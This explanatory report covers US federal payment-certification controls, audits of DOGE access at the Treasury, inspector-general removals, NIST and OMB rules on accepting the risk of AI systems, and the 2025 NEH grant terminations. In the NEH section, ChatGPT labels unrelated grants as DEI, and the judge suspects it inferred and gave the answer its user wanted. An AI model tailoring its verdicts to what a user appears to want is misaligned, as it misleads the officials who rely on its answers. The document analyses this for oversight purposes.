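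Of the 81 international schedules, the Treasury had disbursed 30 itself, and the auditors made the same two checks on those. Agencies with their own disbursing power had disbursed another 41 through the Treasury's system. Those agencies call the preparer the "creator" and the certifier the "verifier", and the auditors checked that these were different people and that the verifier had certified the schedule before the money was sent. Agencies process the remaining ten mostly outside the system, so the auditors tested only their screening against sanctions. The auditors therefore tested the separation of preparer and certifier for 71 of the 81 schedules.

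The auditors concluded that the payment controls were generally well designed and working effectively. They reported seven findings and one "matter of concern". None involved a schedule that the same person had prepared and certified, or one that the Treasury had paid before certification. The auditors did not report how many schedules passed these two checks, but they listed even blank boxes on forms, so they are unlikely to have left out a breach of the main rule. The domestic sample can therefore reasonably be read as having no failures in 77.

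### What 77 schedules can show

No failures in the sample does not mean no failures among all 56,030 schedules. If a fraction *f* of them broke the rule, the chance that a random sample of 77 would include none of the bad ones is very nearly

(1 − *f*)^77

The 90% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 10%. Solving (1 − *f*)^77 = 0.1 gives *f* = 1 − 0.1^(1/77), or about 2.9%, which is about 1,650 schedules. If more than that had broken the rule, a sample of this size would have had a more than 90% chance of including at least one of them.

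| Share of schedules that break the rule | Number out of 56,030 | Chance that the sample of 77 includes none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56 | 93% |
| 1% | 560 | 46% |
| 2.9% | about 1,650 | 10% |
| 5% | about 2,800 | 2% |

The sample could therefore reveal a widespread breakdown but not an occasional one. Its designers assumed an error rate of 5% and wanted only to estimate it within five percentage points at 90% confidence. To lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1%, they would have needed about 2,300 schedules with no failures.

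The international samples give looser upper bounds on the failure rate, about 7.4% with no failures in 30 schedules and about 5.5% with none in 41. These bounds are approximate because the auditors took at least five schedules from each category, however small.

But the calculation is probably too pessimistic for a rule that software enforces. A tired clerk may skip a check on one schedule in fifty, but a program that blocks the same account from both preparing and certifying a schedule should do so every time, until somebody changes the program or finds a way around it. The demonstration in the test environment is evidence that the block works, and the 77 real schedules are evidence that it also works in the live system. Together, they make a failure rate near 2.9% unlikely.

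The sample is much weaker evidence that no one cheated deliberately. A thief may need only one false schedule, and the chance that any particular schedule was among the 77 is about one in 730. In the case of the borrowed credential, the records would also look normal because they would show two names. The auditors did not test whether the certifying officers had examined the payments, so an officer who compared two totals and signed, like the records examiner in the 1980 JFMIP study, would have passed.

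The auditors sampled no payments from January 1 to mid-February 2025. This gap is harmless for most purposes, but it includes the week when a newly appointed Treasury employee had access to the payment systems and briefly had more access than the bureau intended.

### Errors that two officers did not stop

The audit found several kinds of payment error, and separating the preparer from the certifier would not have prevented most of them. Six international schedules went out twice, at a cost of nearly $300,000, mainly because an official at a paying agency resubmitted them under the same schedule numbers. The Treasury's system did not reject repeated numbers. The agency got the money back 38 days after the payments went out.

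The auditors found these duplicates while filtering the whole set of records for oddities before testing began, not in their sample. A random sample of 81 had about a 3% chance of including any of the six. When the records are electronic and the fault has a recognizable pattern, searching all of them is far better than sampling. Sampling is more useful for questions that require a person to read a file and think about it.

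The auditors could see individual payees' taxpayer numbers in 18 of the 77 domestic schedules. Four of the 18 included clearly invalid numbers, such as ones that contained letters or repeated one digit nine times. The auditors asked the bureau to search two months of domestic payments for the same fault. This second search found a much larger problem than the first, with more than 560,000 affected payments worth about $23 billion. The Internal Revenue Service accounted for 98% of those payments.

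A payment with a bad taxpayer number may still have gone to the right person in the right amount. But without a valid number, the Treasury could not make its usual check for debts, so nobody could tell which of these payments it should have reduced. The auditors classed them as "unknown" payments rather than improper ones.

The Treasury had never run the debt check on international payments since the system began operating in 2004. At the auditors' request, the bureau compared payments from three agencies with its list of debtors and found more than 13,000, worth over $18 million, that had gone to people on the list. Some of those debts would not have allowed a deduction, and the bureau used a debtor list from December 2025 because it could not recreate the earlier one.

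The bureau accepted the aims of all nine of the auditors' recommendations. It said it would block repeated schedule numbers, but blamed the duplicates on the agency that had certified them. The auditors agreed that the agency was supposed to check for duplicates, but held that the Treasury's own systems should still prevent improper payments. The auditors have the better argument, because a computer can compare every new number with the old ones using very little computation, and catch a repeat that a certifying officer could easily overlook among thousands.

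### Who had permission to sign

The software can make sure that two different accounts handle a schedule, but it can't check whether their owners should have those roles. The Treasury relies on forms for that. The head of an agency delegates authority to a designating official, who names the data entry operators and certifying officers. Bureau staff are supposed to check that each form is complete before they validate it.

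The auditors traced the forms behind 108 of the sampled schedules and tested 177 forms. Of these, 111 were renewals, which have only two boxes for the agency to fill in, and 66 were full enrollment forms. Bureau staff had validated 31 of the 66 enrollment forms (47%) although they were incomplete.

Some of the blanks were important. When the effective date was missing, the appointment began whenever the bureau validated the form, so bureau staff in effect set a date that the agency should have chosen. When the training date was missing, bureau staff could not know whether a certifying officer had completed the compulsory course. Some people had also not signed to accept their role, a signature that for a certifying officer records acceptance of a job with personal liability.

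The 47% applies only to the forms the auditors examined. They did not choose the 108 schedules at random, and they warn that the result does not represent all certifying officers. They also do not conclude that anyone certified payments without authority. Still, 31 forms are too many to attribute to a single lapse. The software apparently kept preparer and certifier separate every time, but the people who decided who could hold those roles often approved forms with required boxes left empty.

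The bureau has since added two levels of supervisory review for these forms. The auditors had not verified the change but thought it met the intent of their recommendation. The extra review may help, but reviewers who rely on one another could miss the same empty box. An electronic form that can't be submitted without a date and a signature would prevent the blanks with less effort, and supervisors could then focus on whether the person is suitable.

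### The mistaken write access

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a White House initiative to cut costs and modernize government technology, with teams inside federal agencies. In January 2025 the Treasury appointed two people to its DOGE team and assigned them to two projects on the bureau's payment systems. One examined how payments moved through the systems, and the other was to flag foreign aid payments for the State Department to review. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), published in April, calls the two appointees employee A and employee B.

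Employee B was supposed to have read-only access. On January 31, 2025, an administrator mistakenly gave B's account permission to create, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System. Bureau staff corrected the mistake the next day. B first entered the system on February 5, during a guided walkthrough, and resigned on February 6. GAO found no evidence that B had changed any data.

Nobody lost money, but GAO notes that the account could have altered payment amounts. Someone with that access might have been able to change a payment without being its preparer or certifier, although later checks could still have caught the change.

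The Treasury Office of Inspector General did not count the episode as a finding, because the bureau had corrected the error before the employee used the system. GAO treated it as a weakness in the bureau's controls, because the bureau had no process for confirming that the access it gave matched the access it had approved. The inspector general's view is fair as a judgment of harm, but GAO's is more convincing on whether the control worked, since the bureau would have made the same error if B had logged in that evening.

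According to GAO, the mistake happened after the person requesting access changed the request several times, switching between "read-only" and "read/write". The last entry before approval was "read/write", and the administrator was unsure which level to grant. GAO's remedy is to check that the access granted matches the level approved, but an administrator who compared the new account with the last entry on the request would have found that they agreed. For the check to catch such a mistake, the approving official first has to record one clear decision.

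### What GAO found about the same employee

GAO tested 14 security controls relevant to employee B's access. The bureau had fully implemented five, and another did not apply because the DOGE team had made no changes to the systems. The bureau was weakest at granting and removing access, where it had not fully implemented any of the five controls for this.

In one failure, officials relied on a check that nobody had made. The bureau requires staff to sign its security rules before they receive a laptop, but Employee B received one without signing. Other officials then gave B access to the payment systems without looking for the signature, because they reasonably assumed that anyone with a bureau laptop had already signed. When they discovered the omission, they asked B to sign, but B resigned the same day.

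Employee B had not completed the bureau's security training either. Bureau officials replied that new staff have 60 days to complete it and that B left well before then. They also said they had briefed B on protecting information, but could not produce a record of the topics covered. A 60-day allowance makes much less sense for someone who can read the government's payment records in their second week than for someone who just needs email.

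B also broke the rules on sharing data. On January 30, 2025, B emailed a spreadsheet to two DOGE staff at the General Services Administration without approval. The spreadsheet listed payments by the US Agency for International Development to more than 350 people. The Treasury auditors noted that B had tried to protect the file with a password. GAO adds that the password was in the same email, so it did not protect the file.

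The bureau's software did not block the email because staff had set it mainly to catch personal information sent outside the federal government. Their daily review also left out emails to other federal agencies, so they found this one only when they examined B's laptop after B had left. Bureau officials considered the disclosure low risk because the file had no Social Security numbers or addresses.

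Employee A had no account and asked bureau staff to open systems and show the data on their own screens. This limited what A could do but weakened the audit trail, because the logs recorded only the staff member's account. The bureau could not give GAO a complete list of the systems A had seen. GAO's work on this was still under way in April 2026.

GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three: to require training before granting broad access, to confirm that access matches what officials approved, and to control emails containing payment data more tightly. It did not say whether it agreed with the other three, which concerned background screening, signed security rules and exit interviews. On screening, it replied that the Treasury's security manual already set the requirements. On the signed rules and exit interviews, it pointed out that employee B had worked for the Treasury,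 not the bureau.

That last answer is weak, because a person who can read the bureau's payment data poses much the same risk whichever office employs them, and GAO found that the bureau's security procedures don't distinguish between users by employer. The bureau took a better position in its reply to the inspector general's June report, saying it would apply the rules to all users "regardless of the employer" and require a signature or completed training on the rules before giving anyone access.

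The work of GAO and the inspector general overlapped a good deal, and the duplication was useful. The inspector general tested payments, which this GAO review did not. GAO explained the confused access request and the password in the email. It also works for Congress, so the Treasury does not supervise its staff.

### How secure an inspector general's job is

The Act protects inspectors general better from the head of their agency than from the president, who appoints most of those in the larger agencies with the Senate's consent. The president may remove these appointees without proving misconduct. The main condition is that the president must give both houses of Congress written reasons at least 30 days beforehand. In December 2022 Congress strengthened this rule to require a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

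On January 24, 2025, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, citing "changing priorities". The president had not given Congress 30 days' notice or specific reasons for each dismissal. Eight of the inspectors general sued.

The government argued that the Constitution gives the president the power to remove executive officers and that Congress could not restrict that power in this way. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had violated the Act. But she refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, finding that they had not shown the irreparable harm required for reinstatement and that the president could notify Congress and remove them again 30 days later.

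The ruling confirmed the notice rule but did not return the inspectors general to their jobs. The Supreme Court has since held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026). That does not necessarily defeat the notice rule, because requiring an explanation and a delay, as the Inspector General Act does, restricts the president less than limiting the grounds for removal. But a government that wanted to challenge the rule would now have a stronger case.

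The thirty-day notice period gives Congress time to object and the inspector general time to finish a report. It also makes it harder for a president to dismiss an inspector general over an awkward audit without saying so. A president who ignores the rule removes all of these protections, and if the courts will not reinstate anyone, little would discourage the next president from doing the same.

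The Act also limits who can become acting inspector general. Under the 2022 amendments, the first assistant normally takes over when the inspector general dies, resigns or becomes unable to serve. The president may choose someone else, but only from the staff of an inspector general's office, generally with at least 90 days' service there in the past year, and only after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons. This makes it harder to put a political ally from outside in charge of the auditors. It is less clear whether the rule covers dismissals, because the text does not mention removal.

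## Authorizing officials: who accepts the risk of a government computer or AI system

Inspectors general usually examine a government computer system after an agency starts using it. Before then, an authorizing official, in the computer-security sense, must sign an authorization to operate, which lets the system run and makes that official answerable for the remaining risks.

The process comes from NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to follow it.

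### How a system gets its authorization

Suppose an agency wants a new system to handle benefit claims. The system owner, who is responsible for building and running it, chooses security controls such as passwords, encryption and activity logs, and describes them in a plan. An assessor then tests whether the controls are in place and work as intended, and records the findings in a report. If the owner fixes a fault, the assessor tests again and updates the report but leaves the original result in it. The owner may add a rebuttal but may not alter the findings, so the authorizing official can read both.

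The owner sends the authorizing official a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessor's reports, an executive summary, and a "plan of action and milestones" for correcting the remaining weaknesses. If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package first. The authorizing official also consults whoever manages risk for the whole agency, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

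NIST allows an authorizing official to make one of four decisions. An authorization to operate lets the system run, normally until a fixed date, and may carry conditions such as a limit on the number of users. A common control authorization covers safeguards that several systems share, such as the locks and guards at a data center. With an authorization to use, an agency accepts the existing authorization package for a system that another federal body has already authorized, often a cloud service. If the official denies authorization, a new system does not start and an existing one stops. The official can also rescind an authorization, for example if the owner stops monitoring the system properly.

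An authorization to use can save a lot of repeated testing, but it also encourages the second official to defer to the one who has already approved the system. NIST therefore requires the second agency to do its own review of the authorization package and gives its official the same responsibility as the first.

### Who may test and who may sign

NIST defines an independent assessor as one with no real or apparent conflict of interest over how the system is developed, operated or managed, or over whether its controls work. NIST does not require an independent assessor for every test, and agencies may assess some controls themselves. The authorizing official decides how much independence an assessment needs, within the law and after consulting the inspector general's office and others.

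That gives the authorizing official some power over the quality of the evidence, and the official is rarely neutral. Authorizing officials typically control the system's budget or are responsible for the work it supports. NIST bars them from serving as the owner of a system they authorize, so the preparer and the approver are different people, but both may badly want the system to start on time. The reason for this arrangement is that someone who would suffer from both a delay and a breach has cause to weigh the two. But NIST concedes in a footnote that authorizing officials may take a narrow view and accept risks for the whole organization without fully understanding them.

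Contractors may carry out every step of the process except the authorization itself, which NIST reserves for government personnel. The authorizing official may delegate all the preparatory work but not the decision or the signature. The purpose of these limits is accountability. If an attacker steals a million claimants' medical records, the claimants are harmed, and a contractor that profits from the system should not decide for them that the risk is worth taking. The same rule excludes software, so an AI system could not accept the risk, though it could presumably draft most of the authorization package, since NIST encourages agencies to use automated tools to assemble it.

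### What an authorization leaves undecided

While an authorization to operate is in force, it covers every transaction the system handles. The official approves the safeguards and accepts the remaining risk without knowing which claims will arrive or what the system will do with them. This resembles JFMIP's 1980 plan to have someone vouch for a payment system as a whole.

Security officials, however, ask a narrower question than JFMIP did: whether someone could read, alter or block the agency's information, and whether the agency handles personal data properly. A claims system that encrypts everything and logs every user could pass nearly all of their tests even if it wrongly rejected one valid claim in ten.

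OMB has separate rules for that kind of failure when AI causes it, in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which replaced a Biden administration memorandum. OMB states that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process from authorizing the computer system and does not replace it. An AI tool can therefore need two acceptances of risk, possibly from two people.

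### The rules for high-impact AI

The strictest rules in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, health and safety, and access to jobs or government services. OMB presumes that some uses qualify, including judging claims for critical benefits and detecting fraud in government services. An agency official who thinks one of these uses does not meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the official.

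Putting a person between the AI and the decision does not by itself take a use out of the category. But OMB accepts that an AI tool can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the result, so an agency can argue that its staff make up their own minds. The best evidence of whether they do is how often they disagree with the tool, which the agency can't know until they start using it.

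Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the agency can give the model sample cases and examine its answers. The agency also writes an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, its data, its likely effects on people's rights and privacy, and when the agency will reassess it. An agency reviewer who took no part in developing the tool looks for gaps and sends comments to the official who signs to accept the risk.

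This reviewer may be less independent than NIST's assessor. OMB excludes people who helped develop the tool but does not mention people who will operate it or whose budget depends on it. On a plain reading, a manager who expects the tool to clear a backlog of claims could review it.

Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. OMB does not require a person to approve each action, and notes that this would be impractical for a safety device that must act immediately. Agencies have to decide where such approval is necessary, which is harder with AI agents.

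M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its practices for high-impact AI. OMB's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so M-25-21 does not apply to a program that checks claims against a fixed income limit, even if it wrongly refuses many people.

### Waivers and the chief AI officer

The chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular AI application. To do so, the officer must assess the system and its context and find in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to people's safety or rights or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer may not delegate this power, must reconfirm each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary of each waiver and the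 reasons for it.

Small trials don't need a waiver to be exempt from the practices. The chief AI officer has to certify each trial, and the agency still applies the practices where it can. OMB requires a trial to be "of limited scale and duration" but sets no maximum for either.

The chief AI officer's duties are poorly separated, because the officer promotes the use of AI across the agency, oversees compliance with the safeguards and grants waivers from them. The reports to OMB provide some outside control, but an officer whose superiors want more AI is in a weak position to refuse a waiver. OMB could have given waiver decisions to the senior privacy official or to the agency's AI governance board, which the deputy secretary normally chairs.

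OMB also wants agencies to let trained officials accept AI risks at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the program's results. NIST has a senior official accept security risk. Lower-level officials can decide faster, and a benefits manager probably understands wrongful refusals better than a security executive does. But a junior manager has less power to stop a tool that the agency's leaders have announced.

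### An example: screening benefit claims

Suppose the agency with the new claims system receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 9,000 are valid. It buys an AI tool that flags suspicious claims. An examiner reviews each flagged claim and decides whether to refuse it, and the other claims go forward for payment. This use of AI is almost certainly high-impact. In tests on old claims, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of the valid ones.

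| Person | What they sign or decide | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Submits the authorization package | How the system protects information |
| Security assessor | Assessment report | Whether the security controls work |
| Authorizing official | Authorization to operate | The remaining security and privacy risk |
| Independent AI reviewer | Comments on the impact assessment | Gaps in the evidence about the tool |
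| Benefits manager | Acceptance of the AI risk | The expected errors and their effects |
| Claims examiner | Decision on a flagged claim | One person's benefit |
| Certifying officer | Certificate for a payment schedule | Whether the payments are legal, proper and correct |

The authorizing official might be the agency's chief information officer, as at CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid.

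At a 3% error rate, the tool wrongly flags 270 valid claims a month. The benefits manager accepted that examiners would have to give that many claims a second look, which is reasonable if they do. If examiners instead adopt the tool's answer in four out of five of these cases, at least 216 people a month lose benefits they are entitled to, an outcome nobody has approved. The manager relied on the examiners to catch the tool's mistakes, and the examiners relied on a tool they knew the agency had tested and approved.

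The certifying officer does not catch these errors either, because a refused claim never reaches a payment schedule. The federal payment chain has strong defenses against paying the wrong person but very few against wrongly refusing a claim. A wrongly refused claimant has to appeal, so the appeal process matters more here than another signature would.

### What should reopen the decision

Suppose the supplier updates the model and the rate of wrong flags doubles to 6%, or 540 a month. The passwords, encryption and logs work as before. NIST lists a new or upgraded application as a possible reason to reopen an authorization, but only if the change is likely to affect security or privacy, so the authorizing official could reasonably leave the authorization in place.

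Under OMB's rules, an agency must plan to reassess a tool after a "significant modification", which means a change to the tool or its context that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An update that doubles the error rate of a tool for processing benefits claims clearly qualifies. The agency learns the new rate only if it tests again, so it should rerun the original test after every model update, before using the new version on live claims.

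A change of use should also reopen the decision, even if the software stays the same. The agency might begin by using the flags to decide which claims to read first, then treat them as recommendations to refuse, and finally refuse flagged claims automatically. Each change gives the tool more power than the manager accepted. Extending the tool to a new benefit whose claimants were not in the test should reopen the decision too.

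Examiners' behavior can change the risk too. If they overturned 40% of flags in the first month but only 2% a year later, either the tool has become much better or the examiners have stopped checking. The agency can find out which by giving experienced staff a random sample of flagged claims without showing them the flags. OMB requires monitoring for changes in context but does not specifically ask agencies to measure how often staff disagree with a tool, which is a serious omission for a rule that relies on human oversight.

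Under NIST's process, a new authorizing official must review the existing decision and evidence, and sign a new authorization if the risk is acceptable. This keeps a current official accountable for the system and gives someone who did not choose the system a chance to object.

### How agencies met the 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to adopt the practices for high-impact AI or stop using it. Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That total includes trials, uses still in preparation and retired ones.

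FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had neither answered nor published updated inventories.

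Most inventories did not mention waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies to use one. Its chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons from past work in documents, even though the department had classed the tool as not high-impact and the requirement therefore did not apply.

Classification matters much more than waivers because a decision that a use is not high-impact removes all of the practices, while a waiver removes one or more and must be confirmed every year. The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses in April, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. These may have been honest corrections, since one of the Energy Department's tools was Microsoft's general office assistant.

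Health and Human Services labeled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* It had also removed the stricter label from a tool that sorts border agency data about the parents or guardians of separated children. The published inventory contained too little information to show whether the department had misclassified anything, but such a wide gap between agencies suggests they are applying different tests.

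The disagreement continued after the deadline. In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI tools that help evaluate job applicants probably do not need the extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). OMB presumes pre-employment screening is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so this advice is sound only if hiring staff do more than confirm the tool's ranking.

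Agencies also differ on waivers. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that in October the Department of Homeland Security adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. This weakens the bans, because the department's main promoter of AI can lift them alone.

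### Slow paperwork and its replacement

Companies and officials have long complained that security authorization produces more paperwork than security. They complain most strongly about cloud services, which the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews so that each agency does not have to start its own review from scratch. Under FedRAMP's older process, a provider assembled a package of hundreds or thousands of pages, hired an assessor and found an agency willing to authorize the service first. In FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026), FedRAMP's security director, Nicole Thompson, described the search for a sponsoring agency as a barrier for many providers.

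Long packages also weaken the review. At two minutes a page, an official would need more than 33 hours to read a thousand-page package, so most officials probably rely on the summary and the assessor. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. If an assessor visits once a year, a fault that arises at a random time exists for six months on average before anyone tests for it.

NIST's answer is ongoing authorization, which agencies often call continuous authorization. After a full initial review, the agency monitors the controls continuously, and the authorization no longer expires on a fixed date. The official reviews the results at set intervals and whenever something serious happens, such as a breach. NIST warns that automated tools may not cover every control and tells agencies to check the rest manually. It also lets each agency decide how formally the official must confirm that the risk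 is still acceptable. This is risky because an official who has stopped looking at the reports can appear to be approving them.

FedRAMP has gone further with its 20x program. A provider shows that its service meets a set of security indicators, mostly through automated checks, instead of describing hundreds of controls. The pilot rules, *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required providers to repeat the checks on machines at least every seven or three days, depending on the level of certification. With three-day checks, a fault that the software can detect is found after a day and a half on average instead of six months.

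These gains apply only to faults that somebody has written a check for. The provider designs the checks, and a badly designed one can report success every three days for years. The pilot rules therefore required assessors to examine the checking process itself and not rely on screenshots. They also barred assessors from giving an overall recommendation, which is a good defense against deference because FedRAMP had to judge the findings itself.

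Other parts of the pilot were weaker. Assessors could advise providers on improving their security unless this might compromise their objectivity, but an assessor who suggests a fix and then tests it is partly evaluating their own work. FedRAMP (2026) reported that assessors in the second pilot, which ended in March, were unsure how deeply to test. Reviews went faster when assessors had examined the code behind the checks, which suggests that automation works best when an expert has examined how it works.

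FedRAMP made the new process widely available in June, and its new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Finalizes 2026 Cloud Authorization Rules* (2026). The rules also retire the traditional security plan and the plan of action and milestones, as Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026) explains. NIST accepts equivalent documents in a package, so officials can still get the information, but they need to know where to find it. In May, FedTech reported that most agencies had not reviewed a 20x package and that many were unsure what to do with one.

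Automated evidence is better for questions a machine can answer, such as whether every account requires a second login step. It helps an official less in judging whether the agency should depend on a supplier or whether staff would notice a wrong answer from the system. An official who used to skim a thousand pages loses little by getting a dashboard instead, as long as somebody still writes down the awkward questions the dashboard does not cover.

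As part of the reform, FedRAMP's board has also backed a process in which cloud providers notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Eyes June Release for 2026 Consolidated Rules* (2026). Security fixes should then reach agencies sooner. But if the benefits agency's AI tool runs on such a service, a new model could be screening claims before anyone at the agency has read the notice. The agency would need a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has repeated its tests on the new one.

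## The 2025 humanities grant terminations: ChatGPT, program staff and the chairman's signature

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, museums, archives and teaching, received letters canceling their grants, worth over $100 million in total. The letters ended with the typed signature of Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, but someone else had typed it. The two officials who drew up the list of grants to cancel had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to produce many of the reasons for canceling. Unlike the benefits manager in the last example, McDonald did not know that anyone had used an AI tool.

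Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in Manhattan reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. She ruled against the government on May 7, 2026, in her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, and the government has appealed.

### How NEH awards a grant

Suppose a historian asks NEH for $60,000 to write a book. Outside scholars review the application, a program officer evaluates it, and the National Council on the Humanities advises on it before the final decision, according to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026). The chair then approves or refuses the grant.

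The program officer connects these stages. The officer typically recruits the scholars, runs their discussion and turns their ratings into a recommendation, and so knows both the application and what the experts disagreed about. The officer can point out a weakness that the panel missed but cannot promise the historian any money. After the award, the officer usually reads the progress reports, and so is the person most likely to notice if the book is not getting written.

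The council consists of the chair and 26 private citizens whom the president appoints for their knowledge of the humanities. By law the chair may not approve or refuse an application before receiving the council's recommendation, unless the council fails to give one within a reasonable time. The council may let the chair decide alone on applications for $30,000 or less, but it must review those decisions. Grants made this way may not use more than 10% of the year's funds.

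The chair has to wait for the advice but does not have to follow it. The chair of the sister agency for the arts may not approve an application that its council has rejected, but Congress put no such limit on the humanities chair.

Adam Wolfson, who has worked at NEH for about two decades and was its acting chairman at the time of the ruling, estimated that chairs have followed the council more than 90% of the time. He explained under oath that chairs trust the peer reviewers.

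It is tempting to read 90% as proof of a formality, but a chair who judged every case afresh could produce the same figure. Suppose that 95% of the applications the council recommends deserve a grant, and that the chair wrongly refuses 5% of the good ones and wrongly approves 10% of the bad ones. The chair would then agree with the council in

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075

or about 91% of cases. A chair who signed everything unread would agree every time. Wolfson's explanation suggests that the truth lies somewhere in between, with chairs deferring on most applications and looking hard at a few. That seems more like trust than formality, because chairs did sometimes disagree with the council, and when they did, their decision stood.

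### Staff ratings and a chatbot

NEH had almost no experience canceling grants. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of terminations, and in those the grantee had broken the terms of the award.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with these subjects. The ratings did not themselves cancel any grants, and McDonald testified that their purpose was to identify grants for possible termination.

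On March 12, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met NEH's leaders. Neither had worked in government before joining the administration or had any experience managing grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". NEH gave the two men its staff ratings on March 13.

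Fox and Cavanaugh looked at a short description of each grant, the amount, and whether any money remained to be paid. They did not open the applications or the reviews that NEH had collected before making the awards. The program officers' knowledge of each project therefore reached them only as a one-word rating.

Fox then turned to the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted each description into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no, add a brief explanation, and keep the whole answer under 120 characters, or about twenty words. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

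This question was poorly worded for the purpose because it favored a yes. Nearly any project about people relates "at all" to diversity or inclusion. The order of the answer was also a problem. A chatbot writes from beginning to end, so unless the model worked through the problem before replying, it produced the verdict first and then an explanation to fit it.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the period. It also answered yes for a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws and the rescue of old tapes of Boston Pops concerts. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred which answer Fox wanted and given it. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for example by repeating the question with a definition and neutral wording. The phrase "relate at all" alone may explain most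 of the odd answers.

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason for calling it DEI. On this evidence, his review added nothing to ChatGPT's answers because he deferred to them completely.

He merged the answers with the staff ratings in one spreadsheet, which had a column for yes or no and another headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told McDonald where the rationales had come from. Since his own staff had rated the grants a few weeks earlier, he could easily have taken the chatbot's sentences for theirs. A column naming the author of each rationale would have been easy to add, and with it he would have known which ones to distrust. McDonald later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

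### The chairman objects

McDonald found some of the reasons unconvincing. On March 31, Fox had written to him about "pressure from the top" and said DOGE would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that neither the White House nor the budget office had applied such pressure, and called the message a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald replied on April 1 that where the rationale showed a project had no DEI component, there was no justification for canceling it and Fox should let it continue. But he added, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

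Fox drafted the notices and sent them from an email account outside NEH between April 1 and April 3. One version told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and that they had materially failed to comply with their grant agreements, although nobody had checked their compliance. He cited "exceptional circumstances" for skipping the usual notice. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

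Some grantees had already made plans that depended on their grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, alleges that NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job for a $60,000 book grant. She received Fox's notice less than a month before the grant was due to begin.

| Step | Awarding a grant | Canceling grants in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the project | Outside scholars and a program officer read the application | NEH staff rated it for DEI; Fox and Cavanaugh read a short description, and Fox asked ChatGPT about many of them |
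| Advising | The council makes a recommendation | McDonald asked DOGE to spare some grants |
| Deciding | The chair | Fox and Cavanaugh, according to McMahon |
| Carrying out | NEH staff issue the award | Fox sent the notices |

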